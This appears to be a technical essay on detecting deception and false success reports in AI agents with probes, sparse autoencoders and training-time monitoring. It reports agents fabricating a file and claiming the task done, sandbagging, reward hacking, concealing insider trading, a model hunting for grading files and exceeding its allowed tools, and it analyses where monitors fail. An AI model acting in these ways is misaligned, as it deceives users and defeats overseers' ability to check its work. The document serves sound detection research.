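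*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes that evaluators often resort to model judges or human answer keys. For an answer key, experts might list the flaws in an experiment, and the evaluator would count how many the model finds. This gives a usable label when the model omits a flaw on the list, but not when it makes a valid point that the experts missed. The same post points out that a simple threshold for acceptable work can hide steady improvement below it. A graded label would show that improvement and help separate a poor attempt from a fake one.

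Model judges are a risky substitute for a gold check, because apparent success may persuade them. Advani tried five judge models with five kinds of prompt on tau2-bench, and also gave judges the full task specification, but no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. If researchers trained a probe on such verdicts, the most convincing false successes would enter the data as genuine ones. Judges seem to do better with evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent says. Jiang and colleagues showed their judge the changes to the tests and the results of running the code, and its final labels agreed with a human audit on 97% of 305 attempts.

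A more reliable approach is to build the task so that the truth about one part of it is known in advance. *Why do models task game* describes several such environments. In one, the model has to confirm that all tests pass, but the tests can't run because they need a software package that doesn't exist. In another, it has to supply a screenshot, but the machine has no working browser. In a third, it is shown a record of its own work in which a speed improvement has broken one test, and has to describe the changes. In each case, the evaluator only has to check whether the model's report discloses the problem, not judge the quality of the work.

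Research tasks can contain similar traps, such as a dataset with a planted error or an experiment that cannot finish within the budget. Even without a trap, researchers can check many claims in a research report against the logs, including whether the agent ran a control or repeated a measurement as often as it stated. Some other work becomes easier to label later, once a forecast resolves or another group tries to repeat a result.

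Proxy and gold checks can also be used for open-ended work that produces something measurable. Suppose an agent has to improve a method for sorting messages and can see the examples that will measure its progress. The score on those examples is the proxy check, and the score on a set the agent never sees is the gold check. If the proxy score is much higher, part of the improvement was only apparent, but the gap does not show whether the agent copied the visible examples or honestly fitted its method to them too closely. Labelling the case still requires someone to examine what the agent did.

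## Training a probe and reading its score

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records its activations, and chooses which layers and tokens to use. A fitting method then finds a direction that separates apparent from genuine success. The probe scores new work by how far the model's activations lie along that direction. If it scores every token, it also needs a rule for combining those scores into one. Finally, the researcher uses a separate set of examples to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm.

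Recording activations adds little overhead because the model computes them anyway. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found no measurable delay from recording one layer's activations while a 7-billion-parameter model handled a single request.

### Fitting a direction

The simplest method takes the difference between two averages, as Beigi and colleagues did for the PRIME probes. Let μ₊ be the average activation over examples of apparent success, and μ₋ the average over examples of genuine success. The direction v, the midpoint m and the score s of a new activation h are

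v = μ₊ − μ₋

m = (μ₊ + μ₋) / 2

s = v·(h − m)

A positive score puts the new activation on the apparent side of the midpoint, and a negative score puts it on the genuine side.

Suppose that activations had only two entries, and that the averages were (1, 2) for genuine success and (3, 1) for apparent success. Then

v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

m = (2, 1.5)

A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores

s = 2 × (2.5 − 2) + (−1) × (1 − 1.5) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

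so the probe places it on the apparent side. The score of 1.5 is not a probability. It has a meaning only in comparison with the scores of other examples.

The difference in means ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages. If the first entry varied a great deal for reasons unrelated to success, the direction (2, −1) would still give it the larger weight. Logistic regression avoids this by choosing the weights that best predict the training labels. It estimates the probability p that an activation comes from apparent success:

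p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one weight for each entry of the activation, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ [−yᵢ log pᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 if example i is an apparent success and 0 if it is genuine. The sum is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct labels. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Probes need it because an activation can have more entries than the dataset has examples, so that accidental differences may be enough to fit the training labels perfectly.

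Neither method is always the better detector. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the two on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the difference in means was better at detecting sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio attribute part of this reversal to the data.

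### Choosing layers and tokens

The usual way to choose a layer is to fit a probe at each one and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. But the layer may matter less than the prompts used to train the probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They varied the layer, the tokens, the facts in the training examples, and the pair of prompts that asked for honesty or deception. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. They tested only three layers, so a very early layer could still do badly. Even so, the results suggest that researchers should spend more time on the contrast between honest and deceptive examples than on the choice of layer or tokens.

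Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tried every layer of four models from the later Gemma 3 family. The best layer ranged from 31% to 97% of the way through the network, and the uncertainty was so large that the results barely favoured any depth. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoided choosing a single layer by giving their probes activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

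Researchers usually restrict the probe to the tokens of the model's answer. This excludes the tokens of any instruction to deceive, but the answer's activations still carry some information about that instruction.

Long agent runs pose a further problem because they have no obvious point at which to read the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues create one by adding a question to the transcript after each action, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for. They write the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. Anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out. Greenblatt also questioned his agents directly, but he had to rely on what they admitted. Because Hollinsworth and colleagues supply both replies, their method does not depend on the agent answering honestly.

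### Combining token scores

A 1,000-token report gives 1,000 scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several rules for reducing them to one, including those below.

| Rule | Combined score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | The score at the final token | Misses a signal that fades before the end |
| Mean | The average of all the scores | Dilutes a brief signal in a long text |
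| Maximum | The highest single score | One stray token can raise an alarm |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest average over any T neighbouring tokens | Depends on the choice of T |
| Attention | A weighted average, with weights learned in training | The weights may work badly on texts much longer than the training examples |

Suppose the model oversells its work in one phrase of 10 tokens, each of which scores 5, while the other 990 tokens score 0. The mean is 0.05, which may be too small to notice, but the maximum score and the highest 10-token rolling mean are both 5. If a single token in an honest report scored 5 by accident and the rest scored 0, the maximum would still be 5, but the highest rolling mean would be only 0.5.

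*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that attention weighting raised too many alarms on long inputs. The paper replaced the weighted average with the score of the highest-scoring token when running the probe, so that a long text would not dilute the signal from a short harmful passage. For long agent runs, the mean is probably the riskiest choice, since the misleading part of a report may be one sentence.

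### Error rates and thresholds

Once a researcher has set a threshold, two rates describe how the probe performs. Recall is the share of positive cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that do:

recall = true alarms / all positive cases

false-positive rate = false alarms / all negative cases

Raising the threshold lowers both, or at best leaves one of them unchanged. AUROC needs no threshold. If S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one, the full formula, which counts a tie as half, is

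AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½P(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it can hide a failure at the low false-positive rates an alarm needs. If 3% of honest reports score above every dishonest one and the rest score below every dishonest one, the AUROC is 0.97, but any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 3% misses every dishonest report.

Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, based on the agent's activations just after it receives the instruction. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to hold the false-positive rate to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. In another experiment, Gao trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse a request. Training it specifically for recall at low false-positive rates improved that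 recall but lowered its AUROC. He treats this result as exploratory because he had already seen the test data.

The threshold should come from a third set of examples, separate from those used to fit and test the probe. This set has to be fairly large. If a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among m clean cases, the false-positive rate will exceed 5% only when none of those cases falls in the top 5% of scores for clean work. For independent cases, the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% at m = 59. The same confidence in a 1% false-positive rate requires 299 clean cases. Meeting these minimums doesn't ensure good recall, and the guarantee no longer applies if later work differs from the clean cases. In Gao's experiments with malicious instructions, thresholds intended to give a 10% false-positive rate gave nearly 20% on the test data.

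### Deception on instruction

The best-known results on deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They used Llama 3.3 70B and a set of simple true facts. According to Natarajan and colleagues, each fact appears twice as the model's supposed answer, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers discarded the last five tokens of each answer, leaving text such as "The blue whale is the", which could still end in a truth or a falsehood. The probe therefore could not simply learn to recognise true statements. They fitted a logistic regression to the remaining tokens and averaged its scores over each answer.

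The test cases were much more complex than the training facts. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities (sandbagging). *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The probe was trained on facts about whales but could detect concealed trading, which suggested that the model's internal activity has something in common in the two settings.

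Natarajan and colleagues also note that the probe sometimes flagged entirely honest answers. Later work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and harmless role-play. This may be because the probe had partly learned to detect pretending, which both training prompts mention but which conflicts with the facts in only one.

Kumar's experiments give a clearer reason to doubt that such probes detect a lie. He asked Gemma 3 models factual questions, with a prompt requesting either honest or deliberately false answers. In 29% to 41% of the cases he had labelled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite the instruction. The probe detected these cases almost as well as real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively on the 27-billion-parameter model. It was therefore detecting the state that the deceptive prompt produced, whether or not a false answer followed. That state might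 be an intention to deceive that the model sometimes failed to act on, but it might equally be a record of the instruction.

A probe for apparent success could fail in the same way. If its positive examples came from prompts that pressed the model to impress a grader, it might flag every model under that pressure, including one that did the work properly. Researchers can address this by including cases where the model faces the same pressure but reports honestly, and checking that the probe scores them low.

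### Arguing for the wrong answer

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) kept the word "deceptive" out of the prompt. They took multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, philosophy and marketing, reduced each to one right and one wrong option, and asked a model to write a short persuasive argument for one of them. The prompt used the same wording whether the option was right or wrong, and it permitted the model to put persuasion before accuracy. They then used a probe on the last token to distinguish arguments for wrong options from arguments for right ones. Averaging over tokens made the results worse.

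Four of the six models were from the Qwen 2.5 family and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, were models that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. Probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter models did little better than guessing. Probes classified about 70% to 80% of the arguments correctly on the larger Qwen models and more than 90% on the larger DeepSeek model. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly.

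Kumar found no such effect of size. His probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every Gemma 3 model, including the one with 1 billion parameters. The difference may come from the study designs. Kumar's prompts told the model whether to lie, and even a small model can represent that instruction. In the work of Boxo and colleagues, the model had to identify the wrong option before its activations could reflect that it was wrong, and a small model often may not be able to. The smaller models in that study also followed instructions less well. An evaluator classed 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. The researchers filtered out unsuitable arguments, but some of the size effect could still come from poorer examples.

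If knowledge does explain the difference, a marker that depends on the model's assessment of its own work might become easier to read as models improve, because better models can more often detect their own errors. However, six models from two overlapping families are too few to establish a trend, and Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request is true deception.

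They also counted how many separate directions carried the distinction. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from every activation, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. Removing a direction w from an activation h gives

h′ = h − ((w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

so that the projection of h′ onto w is zero. It took about 20 rounds to exhaust the signal in the 3-billion Qwen model, and nearly 100 in the 14-billion Qwen model and the 7-billion DeepSeek model.

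These counts show that a probe's direction is one of many that would have worked. Two researchers could train good probes on the same model and get different directions, and a model with one of those directions removed might still represent all the information the probe used. The counts do not show that the larger models have 100 kinds of deception, because a single underlying difference could appear in many correlated directions. Incidental differences, such as a more strained style in arguments for false claims, could also add directions.

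Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that deception is not encoded in a single direction, but his results are compatible with one well-chosen direction detecting it. When he restricted the probe to the direction along which the activations varied most, its AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.80. With the ten directions of greatest variation, it recovered to at least 0.977. This shows that the signal is spread across the main patterns of variation. However, the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that separates lies from honest answers, and his full logistic regression, which was almost perfect, also scores along a single direction, w.

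### Reward hacking while the model writes

The March 2026 paper by Wilhelm and colleagues most directly addresses whether a marker can give early warning within a single answer. To build a classifier that separates hack-trained from ordinary copies of a model, they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, then fitted a logistic regression at each of the last four layers. Each regression gives a probability of hacking at every token. They averaged these probabilities over the tokens and then over the layers, and counted an answer as a hack if the final average was at least 0.5.

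To see when the signal appeared, the researchers asked the models to reason at four lengths, from about 64 to 512 tokens, and averaged the probabilities in blocks of 64. In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal was high near the start of the reasoning and then declined. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose towards the end. In Falcon3 7B, it rose late when hacking examples made up 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data, and was more even at higher percentages. A monitor that used only the first block would therefore suit the Llama model better than the Qwen model.

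In copies with 5% or 10% hacking data, the signal was also often stronger when the model was asked for written reasoning than when it answered directly, mostly in Llama and Falcon. The signal stayed low in the copies without hacking data.

An early signal is useful only if it comes from the behaviour it is meant to detect. The classifier may instead be detecting a trace of fine-tuning, which could be present from the first token, before the model has made any decision about the task. Wilhelm and colleagues come close to conceding this when they interpret early activity as a broad change in how the model behaves. The changes over time are some evidence against a completely constant trace, but a difference in style could also grow or fade as an answer proceeds.

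The classifier's F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts, don't show whether the probe detects hacking or only recognises the fine-tuned model. F1 was 0.784 on the Qwen copy trained entirely on hacking data, but a detector that flagged every answer from that copy would score the same if GPT-4o judged about 64% of the answers to be hacks. The decisive test is to compare the probe's scores on hacks and honest answers from the same fine-tuned copy. If the scores are alike, the probe is recognising the model. The copies trained on mixed data could supply both kinds of answer.

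### False reports by agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested probes on behaviour much closer to the cases that troubled Greenblatt. Its benchmark has 477 versions of everyday tasks in AppWorld, such as clearing an inbox or returning a purchase. Each version puts the agent under pressure, for example through a corrupted file, a limit on queries or an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, but an honest response is always possible.

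In one task, agents had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

An auditing model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had seen and done. It sorted misleading reports into three types:

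- **Falsification:** a claim that the record contradicts.
- **Concealment:** leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew.
- **Equivocation:** wording that evades or plays down a known problem.

The auditor found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's, and none of Claude Opus 5's 472, counting only runs it could classify. Most cases were falsification.

These agents were mostly closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot record, so Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and read its activations at layer 27. They trained a logistic regression for each type of deception, partly on real runs and partly on dialogues written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each run's score was the score of its highest-scoring token. The test set consisted of real runs by Gemini models, 37 with falsification and 295 without.

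The falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. Its recall depended heavily on the threshold, which the researchers set by the false-alarm rate on neutral turns. A turn is one step in the agent's exchange with its tools.

| False positives per neutral turn | Recall, falsification only | Recall, all three types combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

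With 37 positive runs, 56.8% is 21 runs and 18.9% is 7, so a few different cases would change these rates noticeably. There were only two further positive runs for the combined detector to find, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation, the types that best match the quiet omissions in Greenblatt's account. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the auditor and also wrote the synthetic training dialogues, so any bias in how it identifies deception would affect both the training data and the test labels.

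### Whether the signal is in the text

GLM-4.7-Flash took no part in the agents' decisions, so its activations can reflect only what it computes from the transcript, such as a mismatch between an error message and a later claim of success. The result is evidence that a probe can check transcripts with little compute, but not that the agents' own activations contained a sign of deception. A good text classifier might find the same mismatches.

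The same doubt applies, more weakly, to a probe that reads the model that did the work. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure. A sufficiently capable reader that had the whole input and knew how the model worked could therefore, in principle, predict anything the activations reveal. In practice, a probe may still find the signal with less computation or training data. To show that a probe offers more than this, a researcher needs cases in which the same words are honest from one model and dishonest from another.

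Hollinsworth and colleagues built such cases. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, nearly all written by other models, in which a reply either contradicts or agrees with something stated earlier. They then tested the probes on eight model organisms, copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. When two of these organisms both deny having a particular goal, one may be lying while the other tells the truth. In one such pair, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the written reasoning was removed and the transcripts had the same structure.

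That comparison alone could reflect differences in how the two organisms were trained. A second comparison uses a single organism and compares its denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it does not have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. The researchers offer evidence that this last model may not have believed it had the goal. In the second comparison the model is the same but the questions are worded differently, so each comparison addresses the other's main weakness. Together they are good evidence that activations can hold information about a falsehood that is absent from the visible text.

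That information was sometimes available without a probe. The organisms' output probabilities, which show how likely each was to admit or deny the goal, gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe. These probes also target statements that the model believes to be false, so they might miss a report that misleads through true statements, as in Greenblatt's first example.

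### From turns to alarms

A false-positive rate of 2% per turn sounds low, but an agent's run contains many turns, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If a run has n turns and each independently raises a false alarm with probability p, the chance that a clean run raises at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 20 turns at 2%, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Zhang and colleagues' runs averaged 16 turns, which gives about 28%.

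Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks of 20 turns each, and 100 of them end in a false report. At the 2% setting, the falsification probe would catch about 57 of the 100. It would also raise alarms on about 3,290 of the 9,900 clean runs, so only about one alarm in 59 would be genuine, and the other settings do no better.

| False positives per turn | Clean runs with an alarm | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
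|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | about 1,800 | about 19 | 1 in 96 |
| 2% | 33% | about 3,290 | about 57 | 1 in 59 |
| 5% | 64% | about 6,350 | about 100 | 1 in 65 |

Tightening the threshold from 2% to 1% makes an alarm less likely to be true, because it removes two-thirds of the true alarms but fewer than half of the false ones.

Turns in the same run are unlikely to be independent. A task on an unusual subject might raise the score at every turn, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer runs. According to Gao, the rate per run lies between p and n × p for any kind of dependence, or between 2% and 40% here. Even at the lower limit, the company would get 198 false alarms alongside its 57 true ones.

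A researcher can avoid the guesswork by setting the threshold on whole runs, using the highest score in each clean run. This would lower recall. If turns are independent, keeping the false-positive rate at 2% for 20-turn runs requires a rate of about 0.1% per turn. The falsification probe caught only 7 of 37 cases at a 1% false-positive rate, and a stricter threshold cannot catch more.

The probe could still be useful as a first filter, with a slower, more expensive reviewer examining only the runs it flags. At the 2% setting, the reviewer would read about 3,350 runs instead of 10,000, but would never see 43 of the 100 false reports.

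## Finding features and attributing behaviour to them

To train a probe, researchers must decide in advance what state to look for and supply labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's ordinary activations. This approach could reveal a state that nobody had thought to look for, but researchers still have to work out what each feature means and whether it influenced the model's behaviour.

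### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder is a small, separate network. Researchers record activations from a language model and train the autoencoder to rewrite them, leaving the language model unchanged. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, use a standard version. If h is an activation with d entries, the autoencoder first encodes it as a longer list z with m entries, one for each feature:

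z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

Here Wₑ is a matrix with one row per feature, bₑ holds one constant per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. If a feature's row multiplied by h gives 4 and its constant is −1, the feature has an activation of 3. If the product were 0.5, the sum would be −0.5, which ReLU replaces with zero, so the feature would be inactive.

The autoencoder then reconstructs the activation by adding up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

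ĥ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of the following loss over all the recorded activations:

(1/d)‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant α times the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero.

To see the effect of the second term, suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could write h as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second term is 7α when h is written with two directions and 5α when it is written with one. The loss is therefore lower when a combination of entries that recurs often in the data has its own feature. Researchers hope that these recurring combinations correspond to concepts a person can name.

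The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has entries. Song and colleagues used eight times as many. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), used a million features for a single layer of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A dictionary can still lack the feature a researcher needs. The reconstruction is imperfect, and no feature captures the remainder, h − ĥ. If the signal for apparent success makes up a small part of the activation, the autoencoder can discard it with little increase in reconstruction error. The training text also matters. Marks and colleagues got clearer features for the concept they sought when they trained the autoencoder on general text alone than when about 3% of the mixture came from conversations used in the model's later training. They had not expected this, and suggest that the conversations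 may have merged several distinct facts about the assistant into one vague feature.

### How features get their labels

A trained autoencoder's features are numbered but unlabelled. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and look for what they have in common. They may also check which output tokens the feature makes more likely. A language model often writes the label, because people could not read the passages for a million features.

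Such a label describes the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, and the feature may respond to something else when it is weakly active. A label also does not distinguish a topic from an act. A feature labelled "deception" may be active when a model deceives someone, but also when it summarises a spy novel or warns a user about a fraud.

Feature labels that name emotions or moral judgements need particular care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task in which the model had to delete some files. Because of a bug, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. While the model considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic worried that training on this episode could teach the model to bypass an implied restriction even when it represented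 doing so as morally wrong. But the feature may have been active only because the situation resembled passages about doing something forbidden, in which case the idea of guilt comes from the label.

In another case, a safety check blocked the model from including a risky setting in a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave the setting for the user to add. Features labelled as evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of these. Anthropic's second method, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting round a check, but did not show that the model thought this was wrong. They would therefore be better candidates for markers of reasoning about an exploit than of recognised cheating.

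### From activity to contribution

A strongly active feature may have little influence on the output. To estimate its influence, researchers choose a number F that summarises the behaviour of interest. This could be the raw score that the model gives to "done" as the next token, minus the score it gives to "failed". The gradient of F with respect to a feature is the rate at which F changes when that feature's strength changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient attribution multiplies the two:

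attribution of feature i = zᵢ × ∂F/∂zᵢ

A feature with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.4 contributes about 1.2. One with an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.05 contributes only 0.4, although ranking by activation would put it first.

This method takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every feature, whereas switching off a thousand active features one at a time would take a thousand runs. Anthropic used gradient attribution in some of its investigations of Mythos Preview to pick out features that mattered to an output.

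The product estimates how much F would fall if the feature dropped to zero. The estimate is exact if the gradient stays constant as the feature drops, but often it doesn't. The simple functions below show how the estimate can be wrong.

| How F depends on the features | Current strengths | Attribution | Actual fall when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: F = max(0, z − 2) | z = 3 | 3 | 1 |
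| Ceiling: F = min(z, 2) | z = 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup: F = min(1, a + b) | a = 1, b = 1 | 0 for each | 0 for either alone, 1 for both |
| Joint effect: F = a × b | a = 2, b = 3 | 6 for each | 6 for either alone, 6 for both |

When the output has reached a ceiling, a feature can be responsible for all of it and still receive an attribution of zero, because changing the feature slightly makes no difference. If one feature acts as a backup for another, neither appears to matter, even when each is switched off in turn. When features act jointly to produce an output of 6, their attributions can add up to 12.

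Some evidence suggests that this matters in real models. Marks and colleagues ranked features by how much the output changed when they raised or lowered each one. Large changes identified the relevant features better than small ones, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. The effect was also sometimes in the opposite direction from what they expected, and they could not explain why.

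Apparent-success-seeking also makes it harder to choose F. A researcher can attribute the words of an oversold claim to features, but an omission produces no token to attribute. One could measure the score of a word such as "However" at the point where an honest report would have begun to describe the problem, but this requires guessing where that point is and how the disclosure would have started.

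### Features in reward models

In one setting, the attribution is exact. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Its last step is usually linear: it multiplies the final activation h by a fixed vector w and adds a constant. Replacing h with the autoencoder's reconstruction gives

reward ≈ ω₁z₁ + ω₂z₂ + … + ωₘzₘ + c

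where ωᵢ = w·fᵢ. The gradient for feature i is always ωᵢ, so ωᵢzᵢ is exactly its contribution to the reconstructed score. The only approximation is the reconstruction itself.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used this breakdown to find features that earn undeserved reward. They assumed that an auditor had no access to the original reward model and could only sample answers from the language model before and after training. They therefore trained a new network to pick out the post-training model's answer from a group whose other answers came from the pre-training-run model. They used the network's score for each answer as a reconstruction of the reward, and trained an autoencoder on the network's final activations.

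They then compared each feature's average contribution on known hacks with its usual contribution. They selected a feature if it raised the reward and its average on hacks was more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. This comparison was important because a feature for helpfulness might add a lot to every score without being related to hacking.

For a model whose reward favoured long answers, this method selected 22 features, which covered verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The total contribution of these features separated hacked answers from others with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the proxy reward and 0.79 for a simple rule. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, the AUROCs were 0.86, 0.71 and 0.63, in the same order.

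The features for padding respond to something similar to the long lists of accomplishments in Greenblatt's reports. But they belong to a network that scores answers, so they can show what training seems to have favoured, not what the language model represented when it wrote the padding. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so it cannot be relied on to find unanticipated kinds of hacking.

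Song and colleagues studied a reward model that scores each step of a mathematical argument. In one example, it gave a score of 0.973 to a contradictory step that required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They labelled a set of steps as hacked or normal, then used statistical tests to find features whose activity differed between the two groups. When they recalculated each score by averaging over different levels of those features, the system chose wrong arguments less often and solved more problems. Intervening on random features had little effect.

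A search through so many features will find some differences by chance. If a dictionary has 20,000 features and none is related to hacking, a test at the 5% level will still select about 1,000 of them. Beigi and colleagues addressed this in *IR³* by repeating their selection with shuffled data and correcting for the number of features tested.

### Monitoring training transcripts

Anthropic applied features to the language model itself, and on a much larger scale, while training Claude Mythos Preview. Its autoencoder covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. The monitoring then had five steps:

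1. An automated process wrote contrasting pairs of examples and used them to find features for concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. Researchers added other features that they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
2. At intervals during post-training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation that each feature reached anywhere in each one.
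3. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, so that only about 1% of the calibration transcripts scored as high.
4. Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed clusters in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. Anthropic filtered the remaining clusters for notable behaviour, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

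The first step uses contrasting pairs, so it shares some of the problems of building probes. If the pairs are badly matched, a feature that separates them may track their style or topic rather than the behaviour. The fourth step addresses the problem of labels that confuse discussing a behaviour with doing it. This step relies on a model to read the transcript, so the later steps don't use internal evidence alone.

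Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but never used feature activations as a direct training signal. Rewarding a model for low activation of a feature could teach it to behave well, but could also teach it to represent the unwanted behaviour in a way the feature no longer detects.

#### How flags multiply

False alarms accumulate across features as they do across the turns of a run. With k independent features, each flagging 1% of ordinary transcripts, the chance that an ordinary transcript triggers at least one flag is

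1 − 0.99ᵏ

| Independent features | Ordinary transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

If 20 such features caught all 100 cases of real misconduct among 100,000 transcripts, only about one in 183 flagged transcripts would contain real misconduct. Features for related concepts tend to be active together, which would reduce the number of false alarms.

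To hold the overall rate at 1% with 20 independent features, researchers would need to set each feature's threshold near the 99.95th percentile. On average, only one transcript in a calibration set of 2,000 would exceed that threshold, so they would need many more transcripts to set it accurately.

Using the maximum also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged, so if the calibration transcripts are shorter than the ones being tested, a feature could appear to detect misconduct when it mostly detects length.

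A percentile threshold also fixes how many transcripts are flagged, whatever the true rate of misconduct. If 5% of transcripts contained one kind of cheating, both in training and in the calibration set, a single feature with this threshold could flag at most about a fifth of them. The monitoring is therefore suited to finding rare and extreme episodes for people to read, but it cannot by itself measure how common a behaviour is.

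#### The search for grading files

In one flagged episode, Mythos Preview searched the file system for anything related to how its work would be scored. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search, and the model eventually found files that specified the grading criteria.

This is close to what researchers looking for grader awareness hope to find. The model's search was visible in the transcript, though, so a monitor reading only the text could have noticed it. The feature added a way to pick this transcript out of many others. The model's purpose also remains unclear, since criteria can help a model do the task as well as appear to have done it.

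In another episode, Mythos Preview decided that it could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, and went beyond them. Features labelled as stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active both while it considered doing this and while it did it. A signal during planning could give a supervising program time to intervene. One example does not show how often this happens, or how often the same features are active before a model decides against such a step.

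Anthropic presents these episodes as a few examples out of many. It selected them because they were interesting, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. It does not report what share of the flags were useful or how many bad transcripts raised no flag. Anthropic ran its white-box analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview, which may not behave like the final version.

#### Following a feature through training

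A feature for cheating that grew stronger from one training snapshot to the next might give early warning, but Anthropic's results suggest that such a trend would be hard to interpret. To see how post-training had changed the model, researchers cut off transcripts just before a bad action and had the pretrained and post-trained models continue them. Cheating on tasks and acting beyond the user's wishes increased most after post-training, while deception and concealment decreased modestly.

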